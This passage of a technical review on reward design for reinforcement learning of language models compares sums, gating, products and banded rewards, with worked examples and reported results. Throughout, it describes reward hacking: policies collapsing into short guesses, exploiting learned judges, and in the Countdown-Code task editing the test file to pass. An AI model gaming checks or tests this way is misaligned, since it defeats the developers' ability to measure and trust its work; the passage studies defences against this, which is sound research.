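| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | Over 1,000 |

On easy problems, GRPO needs about the same ratio as Dr. GRPO, or a little less. On hard problems it needs a higher ratio, and the starting policy matters a lot. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels w_A whenever no rollout in the group earns the primary reward, just as it cancels λ2 in saturated groups. In a group of one guess and seven failed honest attempts, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 whether w_A is 1 or 0.001.

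Such groups are common when the policy rarely makes honest attempts. In the last column, the policy starts out making them only 10% of the time. At ρ = 0.3, 22% of its groups of eight contain a correct answer. The other 78% either produce no update or reinforce guessing at full strength, and no ratio up to 1,000 prevented the takeover in this simulation.

A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single ratio has to be high enough for the hardest ones. A ratio of 2 is enough to protect honest work at ρ = 0.7 but not at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.05, the ratio would have to be 20 even with Dr. GRPO.

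### Normalising each reward separately

Another possible remedy is to standardise each reward separately, as GDPO does. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MO-GRPO* to stop the most variable reward from dominating. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under plain GRPO, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, because abandoning Chinese improved the readability score. Under MO-GRPO, the share fell from 14.7% to 5.6%.

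That failure arose from a difference in scale, which standardising removes. If correctness and brevity rewards are both 0 or 1, they are already on the same scale, but guessing can still earn a higher total reward. Suppose half of a large group are guesses that are always short and wrong, and the other half are honest attempts that are always long and right 30% of the time. After standardising, the brevity reward gives each guess +1 and each honest attempt −1. The correctness reward gives each right answer +2.38 and each wrong one −0.42, which averages +0.42 for honest attempts. When the two rewards are added, each guess gets +0.58 and honest attempts average −0.58.

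Standardising gives extra credit to rare successes, and a right answer here gets +1.38 overall. But too few honest attempts succeed to make up for the ones that fail.

The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, whose advantages depend on more than the combined reward. In simulations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, guessing could displace even a policy that almost always made honest attempts when η was below 0.18. Above that value, the action that won depended on the starting policy. Separate normalisation therefore helps when problems are easy and the two rewards often coincide. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause trouble when one objective matters more or when reward models differ in reliability, and both conditions apply to an answer check and a learned score.

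### Training runs on Qwen and Llama models

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was for matching the reference answer. The auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens in one setting and 1 for a negative final answer in the other. The second signal was deliberately useless, since only about 5% of the reference answers are negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

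| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
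| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When brevity was the auxiliary reward in the equally weighted sum, both models ended up writing only the answer template with a guessed number in it, about nine tokens in total. With the other auxiliary reward, nearly every final answer was negative. MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO did no better than the plain sum.

The untrained models' scores are a poor baseline for the collapse, and correctness-only training is a fairer comparison. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model averaged 497, so many of its attempts were probably cut off. This explains how a policy that only guesses can score 0.220 when the untrained model scores 0.076.

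Weighting correctness nine times as heavily as the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse in only one of the four settings. It kept the 4B model close to its correctness-only score when the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, but the 1.7B model fell to 0.040 with the same weighting. When the experimenters tried five auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with this reward, lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative.

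Rewarding a solution only when it met both criteria did not reliably help either. With 0-or-1 rewards, taking the minimum is the same as taking the product. This rule scored 0.219 on the 4B model when correctness was combined with brevity, because a correct solution over 200 tokens received no reward.

Results on programming tasks were similar. The auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, and adding the two rewards with equal weight cut pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350 on the 4B model. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.108.

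On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding negative answers reduced pass@4 from above 0.92 to about 0.08 under the equal sum. Results varied more when the added reward was for brevity. The 8B Llama model learned to reason within the 128-token limit and kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 under the equal sum, compared with 0.766 when trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters performed about as well as with correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell to 0.044. Larger models can therefore fail later or reach a compromise between the two rewards, but the 30B run shows that good early results don't guarantee that a sum will keep working.

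In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the same problem. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The policy learned to meet the length limit first, and accuracy on AIME problems fell from 55.4% to 50.2% under GRPO. When the rewards were standardised separately, accuracy fell only to 53.1%, so normalisation did help here. Many real solutions fit within 4,000 tokens, which corresponds to a high η and probably explains why accuracy did not collapse.

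Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. Giving that reward only for correct answers and standardising the rewards separately raised accuracy to 57.7%.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), a remedy based on the same principle. It first selects one reward as the anchor, then gives the others only when a response earns the anchor reward.

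To choose the anchor, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The developer then samples responses from each copy and measures how much more probable they are under that copy than under the original model, averaged per token. This average is the reverse KL divergence. The reward whose copy has the lowest divergence becomes the anchor, and joint training restarts from the original model.

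Learning a shortcut should move a model far from the original, because shortcuts tend to be outputs the original almost never wrote, such as a bare template or the same negative number for every problem. On the smaller Qwen model, the copy trained for brevity had moved by 3.47 per token and the copy trained for correctness by 0.29. The correctness copy moved least in every setting tested, though by a factor as low as 2.8. The result depends on which model's text is used for the measurement. On the original model's text, the 4B brevity copy seemed to have moved less than the correctness copy, because that text almost never contains the shortcut.

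With correctness as the anchor P and a single auxiliary reward A, the training reward is

R = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ)

Here λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. In the earlier example, a guess now has an expected reward of 0.10 and an honest attempt 0.235. A response that meets only the auxiliary criterion earns 0, the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can never be positive. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and there is no update.

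A second theorem guarantees that GRPO then converges to the primary-favouring action from any starting policy and for any positive λ, if ρ > 0 and η < 1. Unlike a weight, the gate does not need tuning to problem difficulty.

On the 4B model with the brevity reward, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, against 0.220 for the equal sum. Its responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than under correctness-only training, but its pass@4 was 5.3 points lower. TAG therefore limited the accuracy loss from the auxiliary reward but did not improve accuracy. The drop was larger on the Llama models with the brevity reward, where accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. On the 8B model, TAG was barely ahead of the best results from ungated rules.

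Even with the gate, the model also gave short answers to problems it could not solve. In the 1.7B brevity run, 39% of all test responses were short and wrong, although such responses received no reward. The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a language model that learns to be brief on one problem is likely to be brief on others.

### What carries over to a learned score

These auxiliary rewards are simple rules that don't evaluate reasoning, and a policy can satisfy them through obvious shortcuts without attempting the problem. The result matters for a learned score s only if responses in some easily learned style score highly but usually fail the answer check.

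Training on learned scores alone shows that such styles exist. Besides the collapses with Tao and colleagues' reward model, *VeriGate* (2026) reports a run in which a process reward model's score rose quickly while answer correctness stayed nearly flat. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language-model judge that rated each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer, and accuracy fell to 2.4% by about step 700 as the judge's average rating approached 1. The judge was reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, matching the majority verdict of three people on 91.2% of a separate set of responses.

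The danger is smaller, however, when the learned score gives honest attempts credit too. In the three-action model, honest attempts average only η on the auxiliary reward, or 0.1 in the example. A reasonable scorer might give them an average of 0.7, including credit for sound steps that end in a wrong answer. With equal weights and the same accuracy of 37%, honest attempts would average a total reward of 1.07. Guesses that are right 10% of the time would need an average plausibility score above 0.97 to exceed that.

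As in the earlier comparison of careful attempts and polished guesses, there is a break-even ratio of the weights. Honest work has the higher expected reward when

λ1/λ2 > (s_guess − s_work) / (m_work − m_guess)

where each term is an average for that kind of attempt. With 0-or-1 rewards and the model's assumptions, the right-hand side reduces to 1/ρ. If guesses score 0.9 and honest attempts 0.7, it is 0.74, so equal weights are safe on average. If the policy finds a style that scores 1, it rises to 1.11 and they are not. The required ratio therefore depends on the scorer's weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the problem, and it can change during training.

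The theorem does not guarantee collapse when the plausibility score is graded, because its proof requires a guess to earn at least as much as an honest attempt in every paired case. With a graded score, a correct and well-reasoned rollout can earn 1.9, while a polished wrong guess earns at most 1. This fits the earlier experiments with weighted sums, in which neither the Generative Adversarial Reasoner nor Tao and colleagues' reward model caused a collapse.

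The cancellation of weights does carry over, and it happens more often with a graded score. Rewards of 0 or 1 often tie, which leaves no update, but graded scores rarely tie. Partial credit can also reinforce wrong rollouts in mixed groups, as in the earlier examples of weighted sums. To prevent this, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends ignoring a judge's score for outputs that fail a program's check, or using the score only to rank outputs that pass.

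TAG's formula also works with a score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer still earns 0, so it can never have a positive advantage. TAG's procedure for choosing the anchor is less useful here, because the developer already knows that the answer check is more reliable. The procedure is also untested on learned scores. A reward model that favours ordinary-looking solutions might move the policy less in 300 steps than the answer check does, and the procedure would then pick the wrong anchor.

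Even with gating, trivial differences in s produce a full-sized update when every answer in a group is correct, and graded scores make this problem worse. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct responses, one with an auxiliary score 0.01 below the rest. When the rewards are standardised separately, that response gets an advantage of −2.47, a larger penalty than the −1.87 each wrong response gets in a group with four correct and four wrong.

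They also measured the effect of gated rewards in a training run that mixed mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The only gated reward on mathematics was for length, so the 7.9-point difference does not measure the effect of a learned score. Writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Among responses that passed the gate, this score agreed with the main writing reward only slightly more often than it disagreed.

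A comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests that the content of the auxiliary signal matters as much as how it enters the update. They added the judge's rating to the answer check, standardising each over the whole group and setting the rating to 0 for wrong answers. Accuracy on olympiad problems reached 49.6%, compared with 46.3% for the answer check alone. When they replaced the rating with a length signal, also standardised over the whole group, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

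## Counting the learned score only when the answer is correct

A designer can keep the learned score from ever rescuing a wrong answer by multiplying the two signals instead of adding them:

R = m·s

A wrong answer then gets 0 however good its reasoning looks, and a correct answer gets its plausibility score. *HaPRL* (2026) uses this product to train an agent that gathers visual evidence before it answers. Its judge scores only the rollouts with correct answers, which also saves compute.

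Other designs keep some fixed credit for correctness. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.25 for a correct answer and about 0.75 more if the steps match a reference solution. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, gives 1 for passing the tests and only then adds a learned reasoning score. The table applies these rules to the four attempts at 16/64, leaving out minor reward terms such as format, and shows the advantages GRPO would compute.

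| Rollout | m | s | m + s | m·s | 0.25m + 0.75m·s | m + m·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid division, 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.50 | +1.69 | +1.56 | +1.38 |
| B: strikes out digits, 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.52 |
| C: valid but unfinished, 2/8 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.62 | −0.74 | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| D: arithmetic slip, 2/9 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.14 | −0.74 | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Under all three gated rules, C gets the same penalty as D, so it gains nothing from its sound steps. The rules differ on B. The pure product gives B a negative advantage because B's reward of 0.2 is below the group's mean of 0.275. That is useful when the argument is invalid, but it also penalizes a sound rationale that the scorer misjudges. Under the ReCode rule, if s lies between 0 and 1, every correct rollout earns at least 1, so a correct rollout can have a negative advantage only when more than half of the group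 is correct.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) subtracts the average judge score of the correct rollouts from each correct rollout's score and adds the difference to its answer reward. A and B would get +0.35 and −0.35. This redistributes reward among correct rollouts without changing their total.

### What the gate guarantees and what it costs

As with Trust-Anchored Gating, a wrong rollout can never have a positive advantage, as long as s is never negative. The product also needs no mixing weight, because multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the advantages.

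The price appears when no rollout is correct. Suppose four rollouts have learned scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Correct rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No update |
| Only the third | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| All four | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the first row, a sum would move the policy towards the two wrong rollouts with the higher scores. The product produces no update, just like the answer check alone. Groups with no correct answer are common on hard prompts, so the product discards the learned score on many of the prompts where the answer check provides the least training signal.

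When only one rollout is correct, as in the second row, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its score. A lucky guess with s = 0.1 would get the same +1.73 as a careful solution with s = 0.9. The product can reward good reasoning more than bad only when a group contains at least two correct answers.

Some designs still give wrong answers part of the learned score. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), for example, heavily discounts the score for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. However, when every answer in a group is wrong, standardising cancels a uniform discount, just as it cancels λ2 in a weighted sum.

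*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a smooth gate for agents that search for information. The answer reward is token-level F1, and the auxiliary rewards cover grounding, cost and redundancy:

R = F1 + F1 · sigmoid(F1) · (auxiliary rewards)

The auxiliary rewards have a weight of zero when F1 is 0 and 73% when F1 is 1. A wrong date with an F1 of 0.67, like the earlier one, still gives them a weight of 44%. The gate therefore removes the auxiliary rewards for a wrong answer only when the answer reward gives that answer no partial credit.

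*H²R* (2026) compares a hard gate, under which wrong answers earn nothing, with a soft gate and no gate on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A correct answer earns 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its process. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the highest and lowest scores may differ by only three problems.

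In the same comparison, reward hacking meant a wrong response with a high process score. The rate was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. This definition may overstate the problem, because a wrong answer can follow mostly sound steps.

A gate can also require more than one kind of success. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write tests that reveal bugs. The reward includes the process score only if the model predicts the correct output and the test exposes the bug. Without the gate, the model could earn good process scores with degenerate reasoning that did not support its test. VeriGate applies the gate to individual steps instead.

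### VARL: a product with a discriminator

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds a full training method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), around the product of the learned score and the result of the answer check. The learned score comes from a discriminator that estimates the probability, D, that an output is a human demonstration rather than the policy's output. An output that passes the check receives a reward of D, and any other output receives 0.

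The discriminator can receive only the features that the developers want the policy to match, such as the finished code without the reasoning, or a summary of a story. A feature map, φ, extracts these from the output. This keeps the discriminator from relying on differences the developers consider irrelevant.

At each training step, the policy generates eight outputs for each of 128 prompts, and a program checks them. The discriminator then trains on human demonstrations, labelled 1, and on policy outputs that passed the check, labelled 0. Failed outputs get zero reward whatever their score, so the discriminator does not need to train on them. Including them would let it distinguish policy outputs from demonstrations partly by detecting errors, which the check already does. R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, instead used wrong answers as negative examples.

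Three further measures keep the training stable. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent and half come from the whole run so far, so that it can still identify the kinds of output the policy produced earlier. It stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%, because a discriminator that is nearly always right gives almost every output the same low score.

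Like Dr. GRPO, VARL does not divide by the standard deviation, so nearly equal scores in an all-correct group produce only a small update. If the only correct answer in a group of four is a lucky guess with a score of 0.1, its advantage is 0.075, compared with 1.73 if VARL did divide.

### Pass rate times closeness

Because failed outputs earn nothing, the expected reward splits into two factors:

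expected reward = pass rate × average score of the outputs that pass

If a policy passes 60% of the time and its passing outputs score 0.4 on average, its average reward is 0.24. It can raise this by passing more often or by writing passing outputs that look more human. The reward also rises, to 0.25, if the pass rate falls to 50% while the average score rises to 0.5. So although the gate protects correctness within each group, the policy can still give up some accuracy for a higher score. Fixed credit for correctness makes that trade less attractive. With m + m·s, the same change would lower the average reward from 0.84 to 0.75.

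The second factor measures how closely the policy's passing outputs match the demonstrations. As with expert rationales, an ideal discriminator scores each feature as D = p(human) / (p(human) + p(policy)). Suppose human bug fixes are 90% small edits and 10% rewrites, while the policy's passing fixes are 30% small edits and 70% rewrites. A small edit then scores 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and a rewrite scores 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the policy's passing fixes average 0.31. If the policy matches the human proportions, both kinds score 0.5.

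The reward does not favor overshooting either. If the policy made only small edits, each would earn 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, and a rewrite would earn nearly 1. Unlike a fixed reward model, this reward therefore discourages the policy from repeating one successful pattern. Damani and colleagues prove that the average score equals 1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 2.

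### Why the score must be positive and bounded

R-AIRL converts the discriminator's score D to log-odds before using it as a reward. Multiplying these log-odds by the answer check (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) would be a serious mistake. A passing output with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39 and a failed one would earn 0, so the policy would do better by failing. With an ideal discriminator, the average log-odds of the policy's outputs are always zero or negative, so raising the pass rate never raises the expected reward.

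The score also needs an upper limit, because one output with a very large score would dominate its group. The table compares the four conversions that Damani and colleagues considered.

| Conversion | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Positive | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)) | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 | No | No |
| Softplus of the log-odds | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 | Yes | No |
| Square root of the odds | 0.33 | 1 | 9.95 | Yes | No |
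| D itself | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

Only the unconverted probability meets both conditions, and VARL uses it. A reward model's raw score can fail both, so a designer would have to convert it, for example with the sigmoid function, before multiplying.

A factor of zero is also a problem, because it makes the whole product zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies penalties for four kinds of low-value step, so it keeps each factor above zero. For example, with a penalty weight of 0.5, a rationale in which 40% of steps are redundant would keep 80% of its reward.

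### Bug fixing and stories

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on repairing Python programs, using 22,000 training examples, 500 test examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each example came with a human fix and with unit tests that served as the check. The discriminator saw the problem, the faulty program and the repaired code, but not the policy's reasoning.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone. But the policy trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were close in size to human fixes. Imitating the human fixes directly, or training on the discriminator's score alone, produced small edits but little or no gain in accuracy.

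In one published example, a program stored the result of Python's in-place sort, which is always `None`, and used the wrong operator for powers. VARL corrected both errors and left the rest of the code unchanged, but in its rationale it wrote only that there might be an issue with the sorting or the logic. Neither part of the reward assessed that rationale, so the experiment supports multiplying the two parts as a way to shape the final code, not the reasoning behind it.

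The second task was writing stories from prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 25,000 human stories as demonstrations. No program can check a story, so the check was whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the policy's story better than a human one. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault nearly absent under the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones on 15 features such as genre, pacing and dialogue.

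When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories then swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues instead used a feature map that gave the discriminator only Gemini's summary of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Training became steadier and the judge's reward rose.

### Countdown-Code and a flawed check

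The third task tests what happens when the model can cheat the check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) asks a model to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 by writing 54/2 + 29. The model receives a solution file to complete and a test file that checks the solution, and it must return both. The training reward runs the returned test on the returned solution, so a model can pass by altering the test. A separate evaluation with the original test measures true accuracy.

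Damani and colleagues used 15,000 training problems, 800 test problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them were cheats that changed the test. The discriminator received the two returned files but not the reasoning. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as in a run trained on the original test.

Damani and colleagues also tried the common alternative of fine-tuning the model on demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The policy cheated in over 96% of cases at all three penalty strengths, including zero, compared with 1% for VARL. They explain that the penalty works token by token and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, whereas the discriminator scores the output as a whole.

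Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back. The formula for D may explain this. If half of the passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, a cheating output scores 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and an honest one scores 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. But by the same formula, the pressure against cheating should vanish once the rate falls to 10%, so the theory doesn't explain why it fell to 1%. Perhaps a policy that rarely cheats produces too few cheating outputs for training to reinforce.

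### When multiplying matters

Damani and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with the sum m + D instead of the product. The sum did about as well on bug fixing but much worse on Countdown-Code, because a cheating output kept its reward for passing the check even after the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and have an average score of 0.6, while cheating attempts always pass but score 0.02.

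| Reward | Honest attempt, average | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| m + D | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| m·D | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| m + m·D | 0.32 | 1.02 |

Only multiplying the learned score by the answer check makes honest work more rewarding than a shortcut, because a response then needs both a correct answer and a high score to earn a high reward. Bug fixing had no comparably easy way to pass the tests, so reducing the reward for passing fixes with low scores had little effect there.

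The last row shows a drawback of giving fixed credit for correctness, as the ReCode rule and Trust-Anchored Gating do. Fixed credit ensures that a correct answer still earns some reward when the learned score is wrongly low, but a response that passes the check by cheating earns the same credit even when the learned score is rightly low. The better choice depends on whether the check or the learned score is more likely to be wrong. Mathematics problems often have reliable rule-based checks, and in those cases there is good reason to give some fixed credit.

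### Conditional bonuses in a search agent

A gate can help even when the extra rewards are simple rules. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was the answer's F1 score. The model could earn 0.1 for averaging more than two queries per search and another 0.1 if its merged notes contained the reference answer. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, over three runs.

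| Bonuses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.7% |
| Given for every rollout | 36.4% |
| Given only when F1 is above 0 | 41.6% |

The same bonuses lowered accuracy when they were unconditional and raised it when they depended on the answer being correct. The unconditional bonuses did harm despite being small because the training method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately. An agent could therefore gain a lot by issuing extra queries, whether or not they helped.

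This gate is loose, since sharing a single word with the reference is enough to pass it. The bonuses also don't use a learned score, so the result supports the conditional form of the reward but provides little evidence of how a trained scorer would behave in it.

### Leaving one term ungated

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPOD*, tried to keep some signal on problems that the policy fails. Their method trains one student model on text, images and audio, with a specialist teacher model for each. The teacher supplies two scores, which the method adds to the task reward:

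R = task reward + 0.2·(answer confidence) + 0.2·(reasoning gain)

Answer confidence is the average log-probability that the teacher assigns to the words of the student's answer, limited to between −2 and 0, and it counts only if the answer is correct. Reasoning gain is how much the student's rationale raises the teacher's log-probability of the reference answer, limited to between −2 and 2, and it counts for every rollout. If the teacher assigns the reference answer a probability of 0.2 without the rationale and 0.6 with it, the gain is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, which adds 0.22 to the reward.

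A group whose answers are all wrong can therefore still produce an update, which favours rationales that lead the teacher towards the right answer. The gain depends on the reference answer, so polished writing alone should do little to raise it.

The formula can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. The gated term is never positive, so on its own it would penalise correct answers and break VARL's first condition. The task reward normally offsets this penalty. But if a correct answer earns a task reward of 1 and both scores are at their minimum, the total is 0.2, while a wrong answer with the maximum reasoning gain earns 0.4.

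On a 30-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 70.8% over twelve benchmarks. The average fell to 69.2% without the reasoning gain, 69.4% without answer confidence, and 68.8% without both. Each figure comes from a single run. Zhao and colleagues did not test a gated version of the reasoning gain, so the results suggest that the term helps, but not that it helps because it is ungated.

### A product that did no better than the check

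When two rewards are multiplied, the product can easily get credit for a result that is due to only one of them, as an experiment with a simulated robot shows. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The learned reward, Robometer, scored images of each attempt and often gave high scores when the robot opened the wrong drawer. They multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a success verifier, a small classifier they had trained on outcomes recorded by the simulator. The table gives changes in percentage points over training, measured on 512 test episodes.

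| Reward | Successes | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer alone | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Verifier alone | +15.8 | −1.2 |

The product nearly doubled the gain in successes compared with Robometer alone and stopped the rise in wrong-drawer failures, but the verifier did just as well without Robometer. The difference in successes between the last two rows was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.2, and each row pools five or six training runs. In separate experiments, where training only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise for the robot's controller, the product reached 56 and 52 successes out of 64 in two runs, and the verifier alone reached 55 and 53.

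The result does not predict what a product will do for a language model, because the verifier gives a probability rather than an exact 0 or 1, and robot control differs from written reasoning in many ways. It does show that a developer needs a control run with the verifier alone. Without that run, shown in the last row, the learned reward would have seemed to contribute to the improvement. Robometer's own score was the only measure that the product raised more than the verifier alone did.

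## Keeping the learned score inside bands set by the check

A gate gives every wrong answer the same reward, so a prompt where every rollout is wrong produces no update. Band-limited rewards produce an update from these prompts too. The answer check m assigns each rollout to one of two reward ranges, and the learned score s sets its position within that range. If the range for right answers lies wholly above the range for wrong ones, a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one, and s only affects the order of rollouts with the same check result.

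### The Qwen2.5-Math formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used an early version of this reward to train Alibaba's mathematics models with GRPO:

r = sigmoid(0.5·s) + (m − 1)

Here s is the raw output of a reward model. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so right answers get between 0 and 1 and wrong answers get between −1 and 0. Suppose a group has two right answers with scores of 6 and 2 and two wrong ones with scores of 5 and −1. Adding m to the raw scores would give 7, 3, 5 and −1, which puts a wrong answer above a right one. The Qwen formula gives 0.95, 0.73, −0.08 and −0.62.

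Subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference in GRPO, because the group mean falls by the same amount. The formula is therefore equivalent to an equally weighted sum of the answer check and a bounded score. The two ranges also meet at 0, so a very plausible wrong answer and a very implausible right one receive almost the same reward.

In a saturated group, the sigmoid of s alone would determine the advantages, but Yang and colleagues chose prompts for which such groups were rare. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the 66,000 prompts with two to five correct responses. During training they sampled 32 responses per prompt, so if the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, all 32 fail in only about one in 10,000 groups. Their benchmark tables cover the finished models and so do not show how much the combined reward contributed.

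### Two narrow bands

Tao and colleagues developed the idea further in Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO). Their method first separates a prompt's rollouts into right and wrong, then rescales the reward model's scores within each class:

u = (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

reward = −α + 2α·u for a wrong answer

reward = 1 − β + 2β·u for a right answer

The minimum and maximum are computed within the rollout's own class, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The lowest-scoring rollout in each class has u = 0, and the highest has u close to 1. The ranges α and β set how far the reward can move from 0 or 1. With α = β = 0.05, the example group gets the following rewards.

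| Rollout | s | Qwen2.5-Math reward | Advantage | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 0.95 | +1.12 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Right | 2 | 0.73 | +0.77 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.08 | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.62 | −1.38 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

HERO's bands leave a gap of 0.9 between the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest reward for a wrong one. The formula allows α and β to each be as large as 1, but the bands are separate only if α + β is less than 1.

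The rescaling keeps the order and relative spacing of the scores but discards their absolute size. Two wrong rollouts with scores of 5.00 and 4.90 would get almost the same rewards as the pair with scores of 5 and −1. If a class has only one rollout, its minimum and maximum scores are equal, and the rollout gets the bottom of its band whatever its score. A lone right answer therefore earns 0.95 even if it was a lucky guess.

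In a mixed group, narrow bands give the learned score little influence. In the fraction example, rollout A receives a reward of 1.05 and rollout B, which struck out the digits, receives 0.95. B's advantage is +0.90, compared with +0.26 under a plain sum and −0.20 under the product m·s. HERO reliably rewards correct answers but barely penalises bad arguments that reach them.

The bands also limit how much reward a policy can gain by making its guesses look more plausible. With α = β, a policy with accuracy p has an average band reward between p − α and p + α. A policy can therefore raise its reward while losing accuracy only if the loss is less than 2α, which is 10 percentage points when α is 0.05.

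In the earlier comparison, careful work was right 30% of the time and polished guesses 5%. Careful work would earn at least 0.25 on average and guesses at most 0.10, whatever scores they received. With α = β = 0.2, guesses could earn up to 0.25 and careful work as little as 0.10, so careful work is no longer guaranteed to earn more. Even with the narrower bands, that guarantee fails on prompts so hard that careful work succeeds less than 10% of the time.

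### A weight for each prompt

HERO's second component gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues reason that these prompts are harder and more informative. They multiply every reward in the group by

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt and σ̄ is its running mean. The constants w_min and w_max limit the weight, and k sets how sharply it changes between them. The main text gives 0.5, 2.0 and 5 for w_min, w_max and k, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3.0 and 6.

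| σ compared with its running mean | Weight, main text | Weight, appendix |
|---|---|---|
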